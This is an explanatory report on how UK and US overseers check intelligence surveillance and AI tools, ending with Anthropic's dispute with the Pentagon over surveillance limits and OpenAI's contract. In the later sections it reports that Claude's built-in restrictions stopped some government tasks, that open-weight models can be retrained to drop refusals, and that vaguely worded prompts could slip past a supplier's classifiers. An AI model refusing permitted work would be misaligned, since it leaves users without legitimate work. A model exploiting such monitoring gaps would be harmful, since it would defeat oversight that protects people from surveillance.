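| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Federal agencies' counterterrorism records | Nothing | Reports and recommendations |
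| Inspectors general (US) | Their own department's records and staff | Nothing | Reports, often redacted |
| Congressional committees (US) | Secret briefings and documents they can subpoena | Nothing directly, but Congress writes the laws and budgets | Hearings and reports |

After an inspection in November 2023, IPCO asked the Foreign Office for documents that officials had cited when seeking authorisation for secret activities overseas. On 3 July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused, arguing that the documents fell outside IPCO's remit. No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. IPCO sent the next Foreign Secretary its own analysis and a formal demand, and had received the documents by September, about ten months after the inspection.

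The FISA Court has no inspectors, so it relies on the government to report breaches, as the court's rules require. Normally only government lawyers appear before it, so since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae, who can argue for privacy or explain technology. The 2024 Act requires the court to appoint an adviser for the yearly Section 702 review unless it considers that inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. But that adviser should, as far as practicable, address only the issues the court identifies, which makes it harder to raise problems the judges have missed.

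Members of Congress can read secret rulings but usually can't tell the public what is in them. For example, Senator Wyden warned of "serious abuses" in the court's March 2026 opinion without saying what they were.

### The UK Commissioner's latest figures

Errors at the three British agencies rose by half in 2024, according to IPCO:

| Agency | Errors in 2023 | Errors in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 | 143 | 203 |
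| MI6 | 20 | 14 |
| GCHQ | 59 | 116 |
| Total | 222 | 333 |

Most of MI5's increase came from the stricter checks on bulk personal datasets. At GCHQ, errors involving bulk interception and bulk hacking rose from 38 to 75, which IPCO attributes to better reporting by staff and more internal reviews. That is plausible, but worse conduct could also have raised the number. An error rate would help to settle the question. IPCO puts errors in requests for communications data at about 0.5 per cent of authorisations, but nobody publishes the number of searches that analysts make in bulk data, which a similar rate would require.

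IPCO judged none of the 333 errors serious. An error counts as serious only if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm and it is in the public interest to tell that person. In 2023 IPCO investigated 11 potentially serious errors across all public authorities and judged two serious, according to its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*. One concerned the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. If an analyst mistypes an address and opens the wrong person's emails, that person will probably never hear about it and so has no particular reason to complain.

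IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. In 2023 it asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their removable devices, such as laptops and USB sticks. Both agencies were unable to find a considerable number of them. Some of the missing devices might have held top secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN.

IPCO has also questioned the secret list of operational purposes, which is supposed to limit what analysts may look for in intercepted data. No agency has ever applied to change a purpose. IPCO thinks this may mean that some descriptions are too general, or that the agencies need broad wording to respond quickly to a crisis. If the descriptions are too general, the list restricts searches less than Parliament intended.

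Another dispute ended with the government dropping a rule. Under the code of practice on communications data, agencies were not supposed to invite phone and internet companies to volunteer customers' data by relying on exemptions in data protection law. At a 2023 inspection, IPCO found that MI5 had arrangements with companies that seemed to break this rule, and that GCHQ interpreted the rule the same way as MI5. The agencies argued that no exemption was necessary, partly because customers could learn from the statutes that companies may share data with the agencies. Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to do this and recorded an error. But he accepted that the rule was unworkable if applied strictly, and the government left it out of the new code in June 2025.

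These reports come out long after the years they cover. Leveson sent his report on 2024 to the Prime Minister in July 2025, and Parliament received it that December. IPCO's *Annual Reports* gives May 2025 as the publication date for the report on 2023, almost 17 months after that year ended. An agency could therefore be routinely using AI in a new way before the public reads about the first inspection of it.

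### Who found the problems, and how long it took

| Problem | Who found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 kept data in systems that might not delete it on time | MI5, by 2015 or 2016, and IPCO in November 2018 | The tribunal ruled in January 2023 |
| FBI staff searched improperly for Americans | Justice Department lawyers, in about 2016 | Widespread breaches continued until 2021 |
| An FBI filter tool ran searches that nobody counted | Justice Department lawyers, in August 2024 | The department told the FBI to switch it off about six months later |

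Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that MI5 knew of problems with its stored data as early as 2015 and 2016, and that internal documents compared some areas to the "Wild West". MI5 told neither the Home Secretary nor its overseers. In November 2018, IPCO and members of its Technology Advisory Panel found "serious deficiencies" in the computer systems, and inspectors then spent 48 days at MI5 between March and September 2019. By then, MI5 had been storing data unlawfully since late 2014.

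To its credit, IPCO found the problem within about 14 months of opening. The tribunal had no inspectors and could rule on the problem only because Liberty and Privacy International brought a claim after documents became public.

A later case showed how much IPCO still depends on what the agencies tell it. In June 2025 the BBC reported that MI5 had persuaded IPCO to change a draft report that criticised MI5's handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent. IPCO told the BBC that MI5's assurances were "incorrect" and that it had been "misled". A journalist, rather than an inspector, discovered this. The case concerned an informant, not bulk data, but it is a reason for caution about IPCO's general praise for a "healthy culture of self-reporting".

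Justice Department lawyers noticed the FBI's improper searches but could not get them stopped quickly, even after the FISA Court ruled against the FBI in 2018. One reason was that they disagreed with the FBI's lawyers about the law. EPIC (2022) summarised an inspector general's finding that the two groups often differed over basic definitions, and that poor communication substantially delayed reports to the court.

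### The latest review of FBI searches

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reviewed the year from April 2024 to April 2025, the first under the new search rules. Department lawyers had examined about 9,089 searches that the FBI labelled as US-person queries, and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard for a search. In the other 59, staff made a different mistake, such as not getting approval first.

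| Period | Who checked | Share of searches that met the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | FBI auditors, from a sample | 82% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | FBI auditors, from a sample | 96% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Justice Department lawyers, all labelled US-person queries | 99.3% |

The comparison is rough because both samples included foreigners and other FISA data, but that cannot explain so large an improvement. The Inspector General declined to conclude from one good year that the problem was over. None of these checks would have caught the unlogged clicks in the filter tool. The FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, who had to approve the most sensitive searches, refused an interview. The Inspector General did not try to compel one, mainly because Bongino had taken office near the end of the period.

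The FBI's own audit office has become weaker. Attorney General William Barr ordered its creation in 2020 under an assistant director. At the time of the review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that it would abolish the assistant director's post and move the office into another division. The Inspector General wanted the Justice Department to keep reviewing every US-person query, partly because the department's lawyers are independent of the FBI. Under the 2024 Act, that duty was due to end by 20 April 2026.

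The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found a similar weakness in how the FBI oversees assessments, which are preliminary inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime (GAO, 2026). The FBI relies on staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments. It acknowledged that this probably undercounts breaches, but had not examined whether other tools could find the unreported ones.

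### Who can sue

If the Londoner suspects that GCHQ has read her emails, she can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without paying a fee or proving that GCHQ did anything. She needs some reason to think her situation puts her at risk, since the tribunal ruled in 2016 that a general belief in mass surveillance isn't enough. The tribunal can demand GCHQ's records and examine them in a closed hearing without her. It can also decide a legal question in public by assuming her allegations are true, so GCHQ doesn't have to confirm them.

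When someone loses a case against GCHQ at the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the tribunal normally tells them only that it has made no determination in their favour. They don't learn whether GCHQ read their emails lawfully or never touched them. They also can't answer evidence they haven't seen, although the tribunal can appoint a lawyer to help it test the secret material.

Suing the NSA is difficult because an American federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners who were likely targets. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they had no standing.

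Justice Alito wrote that the plaintiffs' alleged injury depended on a series of speculative events, so it wasn't "certainly impending". The government would have to target their contacts, use Section 702 to do so, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in collecting the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' own communications among them. Some plaintiffs had paid for flights to speak to contacts in person, but the Court said people could not create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. The Snowden disclosures began just over three months after the ruling.

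Those disclosures helped the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, get further. It sued the NSA in March 2015 over upstream collection, arguing that its international communications were so numerous and took so many routes that the NSA must be copying some of them. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2017. In 2021 the same court accepted that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to justify a trial, but still ended the case.

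The appeals court upheld the dismissal of Wikimedia's lawsuit against the NSA because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Two of the three judges thought the NSA could not defend itself without revealing how upstream collection worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in February 2023, so the case ended after almost eight years without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

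The British approach would have avoided this result, because a tribunal that can read secret evidence can rule on a claim without making the evidence public. American judges also read classified material, including in criminal cases, but the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) that FISA's procedure for reviewing such evidence privately does not displace the state secrets privilege. An American may therefore have the best chance of a ruling when prosecuted with evidence from Section 702, as Agron Hasbajrami was, because the government must then notify the defendant that it is using such evidence.

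The Londoner has a US remedy that her friend lacks. Britain is an approved country under Executive Order 14086, so she can complain about US signals intelligence without showing that an agency collected her data. She too would receive a standard answer that neither confirms nor denies surveillance.

### The US oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, after they declined to resign. One seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

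Felten and LeBlanc sued. The statute doesn't expressly require a president to have a reason for removing a member, but they argued that a board created to watch the executive branch couldn't do so if the president could dismiss its members at will. The government replied that the president may remove officials who exercise executive power unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton agreed with the two members and ordered their return. An appeals court suspended the order on 1 July while it considered the case.

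The board still had no quorum when its staff wrote their 2026 report on Section 702. Staff can finish existing work and publish it under their own names, but not as the findings of a board that has debated the evidence and voted. This is a considerable loss, because few overseers check an agency's claimed successes one by one, as the board did for bulk phone records in 2014. The board also had no quorum in September 2025, when it favourably reviewed agency policies under Executive Order 14086.

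### Whether overseers can examine AI tools

To check an AI system properly, an inspector would need its logs, its error rates and a chance to test it on real data. IPCO has publicly done more to prepare for this than the other bodies. IPCO (2025) announced in March that its inspectors would ask how agencies use AI, and in particular whether AI increases the number of people they can investigate or changes how much they intrude on privacy. The questions cover AI features in ordinary commercial software as well as purpose-built tools. IPCO's report on 2024 describes this approach but gives no findings about any particular system.

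The Technology Advisory Panel provides the technical advice. According to Computer Weekly, its six members each have a contract for 20 days a year, a total of 120 days for advice that covers about 600 public authorities. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, says she works more than her allotted time. The members have security clearance and attend AI workshops at GCHQ. Three are academics. At least two of the others had careers at GCHQ, which gives them useful knowledge but makes some critics doubt their independence.

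IPCO once tried to appoint an outsider, Eric Kind, as head of investigations. MI5 objected because of Kind's work with privacy groups, and the Home Office refused him clearance. A court later found the refusal unfair.

The Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) lists questions for each stage of a model's life, from the first idea to the use of its results. One is whether people can inspect the results at all, given how fast the model produces them. Another is whether one model's output goes straight into a second model without a person checking it. If one program mistranscribes the engineer's call and another uses the transcript to label the cousin a suspect, that second question should reveal the missing check. But the aid has no pass mark, and it states that it is neither the legal test of proportionality nor IPCO policy. Calder once hoped to measure intrusion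 numerically but now doubts that anyone will.

The panel also has to be consulted before it can advise, and Computer Weekly understands that Leveson did not consult it before approving the Apple notice, though Calder says that IPCO consults the panel appropriately. The panel can legally demand documents but has never used this power, because Calder prefers to build trust with the agencies. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International replied that "we must verify, not trust alone". The MI5 cases support her, and AI makes verification more important. If an agency describes its filing system wrongly, an inspector may find traces of the error, but it is hard to check an agency's figure for a model's false alarms without running the test again. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* says that much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has rerun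 such a test.

The American bodies have published less. The FISA Court can appoint a technical adviser, but its judges mostly rely on the government's description of a tool. They had approved FBI searches for years before learning how the agency's filter worked. The oversight board held a public forum on AI and national security in July 2024. Six months later it lost Felten, a computer scientist and its main technical expert.

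Inspectors general have better access. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that the FBI had difficulty recruiting AI specialists and didn't always know when a product it bought contained AI. An agency that doesn't always know this can't give an overseer a complete list of its AI tools, even if it cooperates.

The FBI's auditors have also built their own software. One tool lets managers monitor searches almost as they happen, and another, the Query Assistant, scores a proposed search for legal risk before an agent runs it. Staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the Query Assistant might discourage proper searches, and one doubted the accuracy of its scores. Its developers were also exploring machine learning that would help agents write their justifications. This could prevent careless mistakes, but auditors judge a search largely by its justification.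 If software learns to write acceptable justifications, a well-written one will be weaker evidence that the agent had a good reason to search.

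## Government AI rules and AI companies' limits on surveillance

Few surveillance rules mention AI, so overseers have few AI-specific rules to enforce. The US government wrote AI rules for its national security agencies in 2024 but later withdrew them. Since then, much of the US debate about how AI may be used to analyze people's data has concerned the Defense Department's contracts with two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

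### The Biden framework and its repeal

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, published in October 2024, barred agencies from using AI to track or profile people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also barred them from inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, and from issuing an intelligence report based only on AI output without warning its readers. For uses the framework classed as "high-impact", an agency had to assess the risks, test the system and maintain human oversight, although its chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

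The framework banned tracking people "solely" for their speech. That ban probably wouldn't have applied if the NSA had used purchased phone location data to map a rally in Chicago because it suspected foreign funding. Just Security points out that the framework also failed to address how language models weaken the rules on masking, retention and searches.

The Trump administration rescinded the framework. After Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, Just Security still referred to the framework's successor as "whatever replaces it", which suggests that no public successor existed by then. The older rules on data still apply, including Executive Orders 12333 and 14086 and the intelligence agencies' policy on buying data. The agencies have also directed that AI tools be designed to let analysts meet the usual standards for sourcing their reports.

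The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has moved towards fewer restrictions on AI. This matters for surveillance because the NSA is part of the department. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. His AI strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board therefore can't waive FISA, but it could presumably waive a testing rule the department wrote itself.

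### What binds the UK agencies

Britain has no statute specifically about the intelligence agencies' use of AI. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, its codes of practice and the Human Rights Act apply regardless of which tool an agency uses, and GCHQ's paper on AI ethics is a statement of policy. In September 2024 the UK signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but states don't have to apply it to national security work.

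The most specific binding rules are in Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The agencies must process personal data lawfully and for specified purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and hold no more of it than they need. They may not use automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects someone, unless the law requires or authorises it, the person consents, or the decision is connected with a contract with that person. If an agency has applied the results of data processing to someone, that person can ask for the reasoning behind the processing.

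Suppose a model wrongly labels the Londoner a supporter of violence and automatically adds her to a watchlist, so that officers stop her at an airport. That could breach the accuracy rule and the rule on automated decisions. But if an official approves the model's suggestion after a quick look, the agency can argue that a person made the decision.

The Act also lets an agency disregard most of these duties and rights where national security requires it, though the agency must still process data lawfully and keep it secure. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, unless someone directly affected appeals successfully. The Londoner would probably never learn about the label, so she would have little chance to use any of these rights.

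### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for Defense Department work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

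That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also had a technical concern, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei's *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026), published on 26 February, did support using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

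The disagreement seems to have been about commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Scott cites a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of this data. Agencies maintain that they can buy it without a warrant, so a promise to act lawfully would not have stopped them from analysing it with Claude.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from government contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude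 without the limits. Amodei said in a statement that the two threats were contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

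Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operations, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later told the court that the company's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. This is the department's best practical point, since a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission. However, the department would have needed to call only for a use the contract prohibited, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question.

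### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge under Section 3252 of Title 10, a defence procurement law. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
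|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Whether the procedure was fair | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, Anthropic received prompt notice and could respond |
| Result | Against the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

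In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Michael's memo had warned of backdoors, but Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department installed it. The government backed away from the claim and mainly cited a lack of "trust". Lin also noted that Michael had told Amodei by email the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company an unacceptable threat.

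The D.C. Circuit took the risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

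The outcome in Washington depended heavily on the word "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that manipulation required no hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

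The D.C. Circuit's decision allows the department to bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Lin ruled against the broader measures, including Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic that is unrelated to their department work. Neither court decided whether the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared would be legal.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major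 cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In April, the government had separately appealed Lin's earlier temporary order, according to Anthropic (2026).

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes contract terms that let the department use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other rules, and may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

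Critics quickly pointed out that this still left room for mass surveillance. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the wording left legitimate questions unanswered about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. On 2 March the company announced two additions. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The second clarifies that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought commercially.

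OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise does not appear in the contract language the company quoted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed to the additions but had not yet signed them. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messaging that week raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

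Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asked why the administration had accepted from OpenAI the kind of restrictions it had attacked Anthropic for seeking. The reason may be that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and presented its limits as consistent with the law, while Anthropic openly wanted more than the law required. The department may also have been more willing to compromise after making an example of Anthropic.

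### What "lawful use" excludes

A clause allowing any lawful use excludes only what the law already prohibits. It therefore gives Americans no extra protection where the law is weak, such as when an agency buys their data or collects their messages incidentally. The cousin in Chicago, who writes to a surveillance target in Karachi, shows how the three sets of terms differ:

| What the department does with the model | "Any lawful use" | OpenAI's March wording | Anthropic's limit |
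|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the cousin's calls after illegally tapping the phone | Prohibited | Prohibited | Illegal anyway |
| Follows the cousin using bought phone locations | Allowed, if buying them is lawful | Apparently prohibited | Unclear, because it concerns one person |
| Maps everyone at a Chicago rally using bought locations | Allowed, if buying them is lawful | Apparently prohibited | Prohibited |
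| Summarises the Karachi engineer's emails, including the cousin's replies | Allowed | Probably allowed, but the NSA would need a new agreement | Reportedly allowed |

On paper, OpenAI's revised terms may protect the cousin better than Anthropic's limit, since they also cover surveillance that isn't on a mass scale. Much of that protection depends on how "consistent with applicable laws" is interpreted. The department could argue that the phrase limits the clause to surveillance that is already illegal. But the second addition expressly covers bought data, which agencies generally consider lawful to use, so that reading would leave the addition with very little effect.

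The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger weakness, because the government calls its collection of the cousin's emails incidental. According to Just Security, the government doesn't count such programmes as mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's limit had much the same gap. Scott cites a New Yorker report suggesting that the company was willing to let Claude analyse Section 702 data containing Americans' communications.

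The meaning of "lawful" can also change, because a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333 and the department can rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. The published extract gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons but not for any of the surveillance rules, so the public can't confirm that the contract also holds the department to the surveillance rules as they stood at signing.

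### Whether a supplier can enforce its limits

Anthropic would have struggled to detect whether an employee of the department had broken the surveillance rule. Lin found that the company cannot see the department's prompts and that its limits on military use were purely contractual. The version of Claude built for national security work records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

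OpenAI says it can do better because its models run only in the cloud. It keeps control of its safety systems, including classifiers (programs that look for prohibited uses), and its own security-cleared engineers work with the department. These measures should catch someone who openly asks for a list of protesters, but are less likely to catch someone who asks which of 10,000 advertising IDs were near a park on Saturday. That prompt may not show that the phones belong to Americans or why the department wants to know. The company's engineers might recognise the problem, but they couldn't freely tell the public about a classified operation.

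The main remedy OpenAI names is ending the contract. That would stop further use of its models but would not delete profiles the department had already made, and the company would lose a powerful customer. The cousin could not enforce the agreement without being a party to it, and probably would not know that the surveillance had happened.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, which doesn't require anyone to monitor the user. But the D.C. Circuit counted such restrictions as evidence that Claude was a supply-chain risk. If the ruling stands, the government can more easily exclude a supplier that can enforce its limits than one that only writes them into a contract.

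The department can also change suppliers, so one company's refusal may achieve little unless its competitors insist on similar terms. OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Still, a company has some influence if it is among the best suppliers. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, within weeks of the designation.

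Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, weaken supplier limits further. OpenAI released two in August 2025 under a licence that does not restrict surveillance. An agency can run one on a classified network, where no supplier checks its prompts, and can retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. Such a model may be worse than the best commercial ones at following a complicated investigation, but translating and labelling millions of messages needs much less ability. Supplier limits are therefore least effective against the large-scale sorting that makes bulk data more revealing.

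### Who should set the limits

Hegseth objected more broadly that elected leaders, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces operate. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

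This objection is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, because voters can't remove its executives, but weaker against one that states in advance what it won't sell. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another contractor, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government would still have been free to carry out the surveillance without Claude.

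Leaving the matter to the company is also a problem because Anthropic could relax its limits under new management or commercial pressure, and nobody outside the company would have a say. Brown, who welcomed OpenAI's revised wording, also said that people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies for their safety. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the company's limits mattered because existing law does not adequately protect people from AI surveillance. If they are right, changing the law is a better remedy than relying on a company's limits.

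### Bills before Congress

The Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, neither of which Congress has passed, would do some of this indirectly, mostly by restricting the data available to a model. For example, an agency could no longer buy the locations of everyone at the Chicago rally for a model to analyse.

These bills would do less about data that an agency may still lawfully hold, such as the engineer's emails. A writer in Just Security, whose organisation supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, says lawmakers must also address the use of language models on Americans' data. Proposals to redefine a query would help with searches, but Congress would still have to decide whether a model may profile Americans before anyone searches for them.

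Congress could also turn the companies' limits into law. A ban on using AI to track Americans with purchased data would apply to any model an agency used, including open-weight models, and could cover the FBI and immigration authorities as well as the Defense Department. Inspectors could check compliance using the agency's own records, which a supplier may never see. Lawmakers would need to define tracking and decide on exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapped person, but they could debate those choices in public. For now, the Defense Department plans to discuss privacy and new AI capabilities in a working group with AI companies and cloud providers.
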